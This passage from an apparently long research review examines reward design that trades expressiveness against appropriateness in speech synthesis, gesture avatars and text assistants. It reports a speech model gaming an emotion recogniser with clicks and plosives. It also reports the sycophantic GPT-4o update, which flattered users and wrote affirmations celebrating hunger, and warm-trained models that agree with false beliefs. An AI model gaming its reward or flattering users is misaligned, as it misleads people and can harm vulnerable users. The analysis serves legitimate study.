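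Measuring distance from the recording instead would not have helped. A separate network scored how similar the emotion in each synthetic line was to that in the human performance, and both versions of IndexTTS2 scored lower (0.63 and 0.64) than the three flat systems (0.69 to 0.72). Michel and colleagues blame wrong emotion predictions, but the version with the passage made far fewer of them and scored almost the same, so they can't be the whole explanation. More likely, a line can be performed well in several ways, and an expressive system often picks a different one from the human performer.

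Greater expressiveness can still improve fit when a system's speech starts out flat. Michel and colleagues fine-tuned F5-TTS by imitation on 379 hours of character lines, chosen because the narration described how the character spoke. This raised its fit score by 0.4 points. The same recordings had almost no effect on SparkTTS, so the benefit depends on the system as well as the data.

### Noises that raise the emotion score

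Even when the emotion is right, a reward has to measure how well the speech expresses it. Developers often use an emotion recogniser, a network that estimates which emotion an audio clip conveys. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a speech model learned to exploit such a recogniser.

They worked with CosyVoice2, a speech synthesis model, and an earlier training method called DiffRO. Unlike GRPO, DiffRO computes directly how the score would respond to a change in the speech. If $\tau$ is the generated speech, in a form that allows smooth changes, and $R$ is the recogniser's score for the requested emotion, the model's parameters move in the direction

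$$\nabla_\theta R\big(\tau(\theta)\big)=\frac{\partial R}{\partial \tau}\cdot\frac{\partial \tau}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor gives the change in each small piece of speech that would raise the score, and the second converts it into a change in the model. This makes training very efficient, but any flaw in the recogniser directly affects the speech.

The speech model learned to exploit a flaw in the emotion recogniser by adding mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the small bursts of air in sounds like "p" and "t"), which raised the emotion score but made the speech sound worse. Angry speech often has harder consonants, so the recogniser may have picked up a real cue that the speech model then exaggerated.

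Wang and colleagues kept DiffRO but fixed the recogniser by retraining it on 10,000 recordings of one male Mandarin speaker. People had labelled each recording as angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful. Wang and colleagues also added three safeguards.

The simplest is label smoothing, which trains the recogniser to treat an angry clip as 92 per cent angry and 2 per cent each of the other emotions, rather than 100 per cent angry. This also changes the reward, because the reward is the negative of the recogniser's training loss. Raising confidence in the right emotion from 92 to 99.9 per cent adds 0.08 to the reward with ordinary labels, but subtracts 0.27 with smoothed labels alone. Training therefore stops pushing for a stronger signal once the emotion is clear, which is useful in any reward for expressiveness.

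The next safeguard mixes a short stretch of one recording into another. Training teaches the recogniser to divide its prediction between the two emotions according to the length and loudness of the inserted stretch. If a sad fragment makes up 10 per cent of an angry clip by this measure, the loss gives 10 per cent of its weight to "sad". After this training, a brief click should change the score only slightly.

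Finally, adversarial training searches for the small change to the recogniser's internal representation of a clip that would most increase its error. It makes that change and trains the recogniser to give the right answer anyway.

Twenty native Mandarin speakers then rated 50 new lines, ten for each emotion, on five-point scales.

| Version | Emotional expressiveness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
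| CosyVoice2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| With imitation of the emotional recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| With DiffRO and the original recogniser | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| With RRPO, using the repaired recogniser | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

DiffRO scored 0.13 points higher than imitation on expressiveness and 0.11 points lower on naturalness. Wang and colleagues call the loss of naturalness substantial, but the margins of error overlap, and DiffRO's naturalness rating is practically the same as that of the original CosyVoice2. The stronger result is that RRPO, which uses a better recogniser, scored 0.20 points higher than DiffRO on naturalness and at least as well on expressiveness. If expressive speech were inherently unnatural, RRPO could not have raised naturalness without reducing expressiveness. The loss seems to have come from the way the original reward measured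 emotion.

It is less clear how much the three safeguards contributed. With them, the recogniser's accuracy on three standard collections of emotional speech rose from 66.0 to 68.0 per cent, from 50.9 to 54.8 per cent and from 64.4 to 81.7 per cent. The comparison adds the safeguards one at a time but includes no recogniser retrained on the same 10,000 recordings without any of them, so the extra recordings may account for some of the gain. All three collections also consist of human speech, so a more direct check would be to test the repaired recogniser on the clicks and plosives that the original scored highly.

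The listening test measured expressiveness and human-likeness. Listeners did consider whether the speech matched the requested emotion, but the researchers had chosen that emotion and there was no conversation for it to suit, so the test provides little evidence about appropriateness. Repairing the recogniser also doesn't prevent a system from selecting the wrong emotion. If a system selects excitement for a whispered line, a reward like RRPO's will make the excitement more convincing. *HPRO* (2026) also warns that training for greater emotional intensity can make speech hard to understand.

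### Losing range

In the small model, the reward made reactions stronger without making them more alike. A reward preserves variety only if it gives equally good reactions nearly equal scores, and most rewards do not. Suppose a model has three gestures that suit an explanation equally well and uses each a third of the time, but a proxy reward arbitrarily scores them 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. With $\beta=0.1$, the KL-penalised solution uses the first gesture 87 per cent of the time, the second 12 per cent and the third less than 2 per cent.

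Less variety reduces appropriateness when the model uses its most common gesture in an apology or a condolence, in place of the one that belongs there. But if all three gestures suit the explanation, someone who watches a single clip will notice nothing wrong.

*EchoAvatar* is the most relevant experiment because it applies two kinds of reward training to one model, which makes an avatar gesture to speech and dance to music. DPO used annotators' choices, while GRPO used proxies for motion quality and for how well the motion matched the audio. Neither method rewarded expressiveness as such, so the experiment tests the effects of optimising a motion model for a reward in general.

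| Version | Fréchet distance | "Diversity" | Preference over the model without reward training, dance | The same, gesture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded motion | 0 | 21.52 | – | – |
| Without reward training | 9.465 | 20.70 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO on human labels | 12.39 | 19.67 | 0.085 ± 0.170 | 0.169 ± 0.269 |
| GRPO on proxy rewards | 24.13 | 20.89 | 0.188 ± 0.211 | 0.059 ± 0.191 |

Both methods moved the model away from the recordings, and GRPO moved it much further. The paper attributes this to the model concentrating on a few kinds of motion that score well. This is plausible, but the Fréchet distance can't confirm it. For a single normally distributed feature, the distance is

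$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of real ($r$) and generated ($g$) motion. If real motion has a standard deviation of 1, a model that loses half of its range scores 0.25. So does a model that keeps its full range but moves its average by half a unit.

The "diversity" figure, which GRPO hardly changed, doesn't show whether the model dropped some kinds of gesture either. It measures how far the joints travel from their average position, so a model that repeated one sweeping gesture would score well. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* uses a more suitable measure, coverage, which is the share of real motions that have a generated motion close by. A model that dropped some kinds of gesture would lose coverage even if it moved as much as before. *EchoAvatar* does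 not report coverage.

The reward for motion quality gives another reason to suspect a loss of range. To train it, the developers damaged recorded motion to different degrees and taught a network to score the damage. They based the target scores on the Fréchet distance of each set of clips, and the scores ranged from 0.97 for real motion down to 0 for motion made of random pieces. On new damaged clips, the network's scores had a 0.998 correlation with the true level of damage. Yet training the model on this reward and the audio-matching reward made its Fréchet distance two and a half times as large.

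One explanation is that the network, like FRDist, scores each clip separately and so doesn't penalise repetition. Another is that the network learned to recognise only random damage, and training produced different faults. Some drift may also be harmless. The reward stage used new audio, including about an hour of synthetic dialogue and 100 pieces of music, and the model may have learned movements that suit this audio but don't occur in the recordings.

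The difference from DPO probably has more to do with the proxy rewards than with GRPO's group comparison. When the developers used the same rewards with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, the Fréchet distance rose to 24.97, almost exactly as much as it had with GRPO. Confirming this explanation would require testing GRPO with a judge trained on the human labels.

### Dance and conversation

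*EchoAvatar* also reports a human comparison of the versions, on a scale from −2 to 2. Raters preferred GRPO for dance and DPO for gesture. The paper suggests that dance tolerates or even benefits from exaggerated movement, while conversation calls for the subtlety that DPO's gentler training preserves.

If so, dance and conversation would be like good news and bad news, with one reward pushing a model towards the level of expression that suits dance and past the level that suits conversation. But the figures are too imprecise to establish this. Every preference for a reward-trained version in the table has a margin of error that includes zero, so either method may have made no difference. The gap between GRPO and DPO is about 0.10 for dance and 0.11 for gesture, with margins of roughly 0.27 and 0.33. There is also no sign that GRPO exaggerated the movement, since the joints travelled about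 as far as before.

The participants judged how human-like the motion was and how well it matched the beat, and said which clip they preferred overall. They were not asked whether the gestures suited the meaning of the words.

Another experiment in the paper shows expressiveness without appropriateness more clearly, though it involved no reward. When the developers trained the model without scrambling its movement history, it largely ignored the audio and made dance-like movements during silence and ordinary speech. Its Fréchet distance was 25.92, close to that of the GRPO version. It also had the highest diversity score of any version, 29.58, and its gestures scored higher than real people's for matching the beat of speech (8.46 against 7.78). Using either diversity or beat matching as a reward would therefore encourage the avatar to make dance-like movements during conversation.

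### Testing for the trade-off

None of these studies shows that rewarding expressiveness made people rate a model as less appropriate. *LibriQuote* measures fit to the context, but it uses Gemini as the judge and involves no reward training. *RRPO* and *EchoAvatar* do train on rewards, but their raters judged qualities other than appropriateness. The trade-off is therefore inferred from separate findings that strong expression makes a wrong emotion worse, that training can teach a model to raise its emotion score with noises, and that a proxy reward can make motion less like human movement.

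Automatic measures are unlikely to fill the gap. In the gesture benchmark that uses coverage, 101 participants rated the variety of the motion and its match to the content of the speech separately. An established automatic score for how well gestures match speech was not significantly associated with any of their ratings. A new measure, which checks whether meaningful gestures in the recording also appear in the generated motion, tracked the ratings given with speech more closely. But it relies on one recording, so it could penalise a different gesture that conveys the same meaning.

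Researchers could test this directly by training several copies of one model, each with more weight on expressiveness than the last. Beforehand, people would sort the test situations by how strong a reaction each one calls for. New raters would then judge how appropriate each copy's reactions are, with results reported separately for each group of situations. If the small model is roughly right, the average rating should rise and then fall as the weight increases, while ratings in the situations that call for restraint should fall almost from the start.

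Situations that call for restraint need enough ratings of their own. If individual ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, each copy needs about 175 ratings in these situations to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of 0.3 points. If only one test clip in ten calls for restraint, getting that many from randomly chosen clips would take about 1,750 ratings per copy. Deliberately selecting clips that call for restraint, such as those about funerals or rejected papers, requires far fewer ratings.

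## Warmth and enthusiasm in text assistants

A text assistant has no face or voice, so it expresses itself through warmth, praise, reassurance and enthusiasm, which, like a grin, suit some moments and not others. "What a wonderful plan!" is a pleasant reply to someone organising a birthday party, but a harmful one to someone about to put their savings into a hopeless business. In one public case, a company changed its text assistant's reward, released the resulting model and withdrew it within days. The research on gestures and speech has no comparable case.

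### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Willison (2025), a programmer, had found the April explanation "relatively thin" but compared the May one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

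Sycophancy means pleasing the user at the expense of truth or good advice. According to the May explanation, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs, and ChatGPT wrote some. The reply was warm and did what the user asked, but it could have harmed someone who really was ill.

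OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These include signals for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. It also changed the model's memory of users and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say what that signal was or how it weighted the signals.

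An example with invented numbers shows how a new signal can weaken an old one that nobody has touched. Suppose that an honest criticism of a weak business plan scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up a share $w$ of the total reward, the honest reply leads by

$$0.3\,(1-w)-0.4\,w=0.3-0.7\,w$$

The reply that doesn't flatter has the higher reward until $w$ passes 0.43, but the trained model starts to flatter more often well before that. If the reference model gives the two replies equally often and $\beta=0.1$ in the KL-penalised objective, the trained model flatters 5 per cent of the time when $w=0$ and 29 per cent when $w=0.3$.

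Unlike a bonus for broad grins, a thumbs-up depends on context, because the user knows what they asked. However, the user is also the person being flattered. Someone who asks whether their business plan is sound may not be able to tell whether the reply is right, but they know at once whether it is pleasant, and they can rate it within seconds, long before they learn whether the plan works. In its April explanation, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on this kind of short-term feedback.

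OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. But nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the model.

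The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward came from the same kind of feedback. The test could therefore share the reward's bias, as in Chen and colleagues' user study.

The problem was clear to OpenAI after it had monitored the full release for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat personality and other behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early.

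All of this is OpenAI's own early diagnosis. The company published no comparison of the update with and without the new feedback signal, so the signal's role is likely but unproven.

### Reassurance that nobody asked for

Warmth can be out of place even when it contains no false praise. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* announced an update to ChatGPT's most-used model on 3 March 2026. It acknowledged that the tone of the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, could feel "cringe" because it came across as overbearing or made unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. The new version uses fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

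OpenAI illustrates the change with a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant began by telling the user that they were not broken, although the question had not suggested that they felt that way. Reassurance implies that someone is worried, so it can sound condescending when they aren't. The same sentence might have been kind to someone who had just written that they felt unlovable.

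The new model's reply still reassures the user, although OpenAI describes it as going straight to the answer. It opens with the point that people who struggle with dating there don't usually have something wrong with them. It later adds that the user might not be the problem and that the difficulty is not a personal failure. In this example, the opening reassurance is less abrupt and less personal than before.

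OpenAI says that the update reflects user feedback and that problems with tone don't always show up in benchmarks. It doesn't report any measurements of tone or explain how training produced the old tone or changed it. The case is evidence that users can find reassurance excessive, but it doesn't show whether a reward for warmth was the cause.

### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of warmth in a controlled experiment. They define warmth as how much a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, which show in friendliness, sociability and trustworthiness.

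Researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts exactly the same. They checked a random sample of 50. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open-weight models, with 8 to about 70 billion parameters, on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models seemed warmer than the originals.

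Both versions of each model then answered questions with checkable answers on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors on all four tasks, with increases from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions, such as a statement that the user felt down or a mistaken belief about the answer.

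| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| A remark about how much was at stake | 7.4 |
| A remark about the user's relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from separate regressions, so small differences between the rows mean little. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions and presumably describes particular models under harder conditions.

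The result for sadness is the most troubling because the warm models lost the most accuracy on messages that call for sympathy. In the paper's example, a user feels down and believes that the Earth is flat. The warm model says that it is sorry to hear this and then agrees that the Earth is flat. In the two-context example, liveliness did harm because the model was lively at moments that called for restraint. Here warmth is appropriate, but the model also endorses a false belief, so a developer can't solve the problem just by saving warmth for the right moments.

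The researchers ran four checks on other explanations:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Their replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877. Adjusting for length lowered the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
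- Three models fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral, changed little or improved. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
- Asking three of the original models to be warm, through the system prompt, also reduced accuracy, but by less and not as consistently.

The cold models are the most informative check because they rule out fine-tuning in general as the cause. The study's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, included only two cold models, and the later version adds GPT-4o. But the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. The warm style included "validating language" as well as empathy and informality. Training a model to validate people's feelings is similar to training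 it to validate their opinions, so a friendly style without validation might have reduced accuracy less. A third set of models, trained to be cheerful and informal but not validating, would help separate the effects of friendliness and validation.

Ibrahim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, without rewards or raters, so their result is evidence about training models to be warmer but is little evidence about reinforcement learning itself. It does show that accuracy can fall without reward hacking. The models were trained on warm replies meant to be as accurate as the originals, yet they became less accurate on new questions. One explanation the researchers offer is that warmth in human writing often goes together with softened truths and white lies, so strengthening one strengthens the other. Reinforcement learning could worsen the problem by making models warmer than any training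 example, or reduce it if the reward also penalised false statements.

The experiment measured accuracy, not whether people found the replies fitting, and many conversations that call for warmth have no checkable answer. Messages that combine sadness with a factual question may also be rare in practice, but errors in answering them can matter. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models identify the claim as a hoax, but a warmer one may treat it as an interesting idea.

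### Measuring the balance between informing and pleasing

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) look at preference training directly. They use a mathematical model of politeness that Yoon and colleagues developed in 2020 to explain how people comment on, say, a friend's terrible cake. In that model, a speaker who thinks the cake deserves $s$ stars chooses a remark $u$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha U}$, where

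$$U=\omega_{\mathrm{inf}}\,U_{\mathrm{inf}}(u;s)+\omega_{\mathrm{soc}}\,U_{\mathrm{soc}}(u)+\omega_{\mathrm{pre}}\,U_{\mathrm{pre}}(u;\phi)$$

Here $U_{\mathrm{inf}}$ is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true rating, and $U_{\mathrm{soc}}$ is the average rating the listener infers, since higher ratings are nicer to hear. $U_{\mathrm{pre}}$ measures how well the remark makes the speaker appear to have a chosen balance $\phi$ between informing ($\phi = 1$) and pleasing ($\phi = 0$). The three $\omega$'s weight these goals, and $\alpha$ is how consistently the speaker picks the best remark.

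Leaving appearances aside, the following invented figures show what the weights do for a one-star cake.

| Remark | Listener infers one star | Average rating inferred | $U$ with 70% weight on informing | $U$ with 40% | $U$ with 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| "Not amazing" | 30% | 2.2 | −0.18 | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| "Good" | 1% | 4.0 | −2.02 | 0.56 | 2.28 |

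As a speaker gives more weight to pleasing the listener and less to informing them, the best remark changes from the blunt truth to a hint and then to a lie. People who try to be both kind and informative tend to choose the hint.

Murthy and colleagues gave language models the same kind of situation, with eight possible remarks to choose from, and estimated the weights that best explained the models' choices. They did this repeatedly during eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets and two training methods (DPO and PPO).

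The weights that models put on aims such as informing and pleasing changed most in the first quarter of preference training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the method, since Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama throughout. The data still had an effect, as models trained on HH-RLHF (human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness) ended with more weight on pleasing than those trained on UltraFeedback (a synthetic set that emphasises following instructions, truthfulness and honesty).

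Murthy and colleagues report no general drift towards pleasing people. This suggests that preference training doesn't inevitably produce flattery, and that the outcome depends on which responses the preference data favours and on the starting model. That is compatible with OpenAI's account of its update. The study tested only small models, trained for a single pass through the data, on multiple-choice remarks about things like cakes. The reward model used for PPO was also trained on parts of both datasets, which may have hidden some of the differences between them.

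In a separate experiment, Murthy and colleagues told larger commercial models to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback. The weights on informing and actually pleasing the listener were low, while the weight on appearing kind was high. They had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, but they haven't yet tested for it in models trained to be sycophantic.

### Enthusiasm in a travel assistant

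In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) asked users what they thought of assistants with different levels of expression. At Northeastern University, they had 150 people spend up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with a chatbot. The chatbot had three versions, which all ran on GPT-4o and differed only in their prompts. The prompts set five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) to low, medium or high.

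When asked about cultural activities in Manhattan, the low version suggested a Broadway show or the Museum of Modern Art in one plain sentence. The medium version made the same suggestions in slightly more colourful language. The high version also made them, but first called Manhattan a "cultural playground" and exclaimed "How exciting!"

| Average rating | Scale | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
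| Intelligence | 1–5 | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Human-likeness | 1–5 | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Enjoyment | 1–7 | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to use it | 1–7 | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Trust | 1–7 | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |

Participants also rated likeability, with medians of 4.0, 4.8 and 4.3 out of 5. The medium version came first on all six measures, as one would expect if expressiveness helps up to a point. "Nobody likes a try-hard," Desai told Northeastern Global News for *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* (2026).

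There is stronger evidence that scores rise from the low version to the medium one than that they fall from the medium version to the high one. The medium version scored significantly better than the low one on every measure, but significantly better than the high one only on intelligence and likeability. The paper's abstract goes further than these results by stating that the medium version significantly outperformed both extremes. The high and low versions did not differ significantly on any measure. With 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed modest differences.

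Varying all five traits together also makes it hard to know what people disliked. The low version was less conscientious and less emotionally stable as well as less enthusiastic, so its poor ratings can't all be attributed to its neutral tone. Nobody rated whether the tone suited the task, and the best level might be lower for a tax question than for a cheerful task like planning a holiday.

Rahman and Desai use "alignment" to mean similarity between the user's personality and the chatbot's, which has nothing to do with a reward. People gave somewhat higher ratings to chatbots that resembled them, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. But most participants were closest to the medium version, so these correlations could largely reflect differences in how people rated the versions. When the researchers controlled for version, similarity explained a further 2.5 per cent of the variation in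 trust, which was barely significant, and had no significant effect on the other ratings they report.

### What tone settings can and can't solve

One objection is that many users want warmth, and that a company has no business giving them a colder assistant for their own good. The evidence partly supports this. Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic model, and travellers in Rahman and Desai's study preferred some personality to very little. Leibo and colleagues' account of appropriateness is also compatible with this objection, since what is appropriate between friends depends on the relationship. Someone who uses an assistant for company may reasonably expect more affection than someone who uses it to check a contract.

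But wanting a warm tone doesn't mean wanting wrong answers. The user who felt down and asked about the shape of the Earth presumably wanted both kindness and the truth. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user got both, because people often can't see the error in a pleasant reply. The preference for warmth is a good reason to offer it, but approval doesn't prove that a reply was good.

Companies have responded by letting users choose an assistant's personality. After the rollback, OpenAI said that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and that users would be able to pick from several personalities. By March 2026, users could adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Amazon offers four styles for its Alexa+ assistant: "Brief", "Chill", "Sweet" and "Sassy". According to *The dark side of chatbots with 'personality'* (2026), these styles combine five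 dimensions, including expressiveness and directness.

A fixed warmth setting can account for differences between users but not for differences between situations. Suppose that Ana wants a warmth of 0.9 when she shares good news and 0.5 when she asks about tax, while Ben wants 0.5 and 0.1. A single default of 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.08. If Ana chooses 0.7 and Ben 0.3, it falls to 0.04. No fixed settings can lower it further, because both users want more warmth for good news than for tax. Users could change the setting for each task, as in the prototype in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), which let people adjust an assistant's personality on eight dimensions in three kinds of task. But few people would want to turn down the enthusiasm before mentioning a bereavement, so the assistant has to recognise the situation itself.

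Choosing a tone also doesn't guarantee honesty, since a terse assistant can still agree with a false claim and warmth doesn't stop an assistant from disagreeing kindly. A warmth setting may even reduce accuracy. OpenAI doesn't explain how its settings work, but if they add an instruction to the prompt, the warmth study is relevant. In that study, instructions to be warm reduced accuracy by up to 14 percentage points for Qwen and up to 12 for the larger Llama model when users stated a mistaken belief.

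The people most at risk may also choose the warmest setting, since a lonely or distressed person has good reason to want a comforting assistant. *How can you avoid AI sycophancy?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) describes another Northeastern study, which found that chatbots told users more of what they wanted to hear when the relationship was more personal. The user who asked for affirmations about hunger had expressed a preference as clearly as someone choosing a setting does. Developers can at least measure how each setting affects accuracy by asking the same factual questions at every level of warmth, with and without a sad remark or a mistaken belief from the user. If the warmest level produces more wrong answers, users are choosing it without having been told this.

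## Combining the two aims in one reward

A judge of appropriateness may score a quiet nod as highly as the delighted grin that good news calls for, because a nod suits almost any remark. A model trained on that score alone could learn to produce mostly nods. A second reward, for expressiveness, counteracts this. A perfect judge would make the second reward unnecessary, because it would mark down any reaction that was too flat for the moment. A developer who uses both rewards has to decide how far expressiveness can make up for a poor fit.

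Take two outputs for the same context. Output A scores 0.9 for expressiveness and 0.3 for appropriateness, while output B scores 0.5 and 0.8.

| Reward | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 1.2 | 1.3 | B |
| Sum with expressiveness counted twice | 2.1 | 1.8 | A |
| Expressiveness counts only if appropriateness is at least 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | B |
| The same rule, with expressiveness counted twice | 0.3 | 1.8 | B |
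| Appropriateness minus the distance from a target expressiveness of 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 | B |
| Equal sum, with a penalty for expressiveness outside the human range of 0 to 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | B |

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum needs only a score for each aim and a weight. If $w$ is the weight on expressiveness, A's total is $0.9w+0.3$ and B's is $0.5w+0.8$, so A ranks above B only when $w$ exceeds 1.25. The developer can't tell from the scores whether $w$ should be above or below that point. The sum also lets liveliness offset tactlessness at a fixed rate, as it did for the listener who looked stricken over a lost umbrella.

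Most of the reward-trained systems described so far that pursue several aims use some form of weighted sum, but changing a weight may not change what the model learns. In *GDPO*, a team at NVIDIA trained language models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). Brevity was the easier goal. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached the full score for length within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy dropped at first. With a larger model, the team cut the weight on length to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but the share of overlong answers hardly changed until the weight reached 0.25, when it clearly rose. An avatar can probably learn to move more before it learns to move at the right moment, so a small cut in the weight on expressiveness might also have little effect.

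### Thresholds and constraints

Let $a(x,y)$ be the score for appropriateness and $e(y)$ the score for expressiveness. The threshold rule in the table is

$$R(x,y)=a(x,y)+\begin{cases}w\,e(y)&\text{if }a(x,y)\ge 0.6\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Output A can't win by being livelier, whatever the weight. The NVIDIA team tested such a rule by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With the paper's new training algorithm (explained below), the larger model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent and overlong answers from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent. The rule favoured the harder goal, accuracy, over the easier one, keeping answers short. By analogy, an avatar trained this way might be more tactful and somewhat less lively.

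The analogy is imperfect because a judge of appropriateness makes far more mistakes than a program checking a maths answer. If the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.2, A passes the threshold about one time in 15 and B fails it about one time in six. Consistent errors are worse than random ones because training reinforces whatever the judge overrates. Above the threshold, the rule is again a weighted sum. A reaction with 0.9 for expressiveness and 0.61 for appropriateness scores 1.51 at equal weights and beats B, so the model may learn to produce reactions that only just pass.

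A constraint on the average is looser. If a developer maximises expressiveness while requiring an average appropriateness of at least 0.6, and the model can produce only A and B, the best solution is to produce A 40 per cent of the time, because $0.4\times0.3+0.6\times0.8=0.6$. An algorithm can find this mix by adjusting the weight during training until the constraint is met. Safe RLHF, an earlier method that *GDPO* cites, likewise adjusts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness as a text model trains. For tact, a constraint on each output seems safer than one on the average, since a fitting reply to one user doesn't make up for a hurtful reply to another.

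### Targets set by the context

A developer can also give up the idea that more expression is better and reward closeness to the amount that the moment calls for:

$$R(x,y)=a(x,y)-\lambda\,\big|e(y)-t(x)\big|$$

Here $t(x)$ is the target intensity for context $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the reward penalizes missing it. In the earlier example, the appropriate intensities were 0.8 after good news and 0.2 after bad news, and the best single level for both left a mean squared misfit of 0.09. The right target for each situation would remove that misfit. But if the targets are typically off by 0.3, the misfit is 0.09 again, and the developer would have done as well with one level for every situation.

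The targets could come from people who sort situations by how strong a reaction each one calls for, or from a text model like CEAEval's planner. Either source can bring back the averaging problem. If half of all listeners would beam at a remark and the other half would barely respond, a target halfway between them suits neither group. A range of acceptable intensities, with no penalty inside it, would allow both reactions. The reward still needs a judge of fit, because an intensity target doesn't determine which emotion to show.

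The argument here for setting targets from context is based on reasoning from that small example. Jin and colleagues' rewards and those in *HPRO* also use targets, but these come from a recording of the same moment, so they show little about how well a model could predict the right intensity from context.

### Staying within real behaviour

A penalty for outputs outside the range of real behaviour requires recordings of that behaviour and a measure of distance from them. It can catch outputs that no person would produce, such as the mouth clicks that raised an emotion score in RRPO's experiments. It would not catch A, because people do sometimes react at 0.9, even though doing so on this occasion is a mistake.

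A context-specific range would catch A. Building one requires many reactions to similar moments, as in the REACT dataset, and these include reactions from bored listeners as well as attentive ones. A strict penalty would then stop the model from listening better than the people in the recordings. The widely used KL penalty is a softer version of the same idea, but it measures distance from the model's own earlier behaviour.

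### Rewards on different scales

When a design adds the scores, the reward also depends on their scales. Suppose the expressiveness tool scores from 0 to 10 and the appropriateness judge from 0 to 1. The model produces A, B and two more outputs for the same context.

| Output | Expressiveness (0–10) | Appropriateness (0–1) | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.3 | 1.54 | −0.03 |
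| B | 5 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.07 |
| C | 2 | 0.7 | −1.21 | −0.64 |
| D | 4 | 0.6 | −0.42 | −0.39 |

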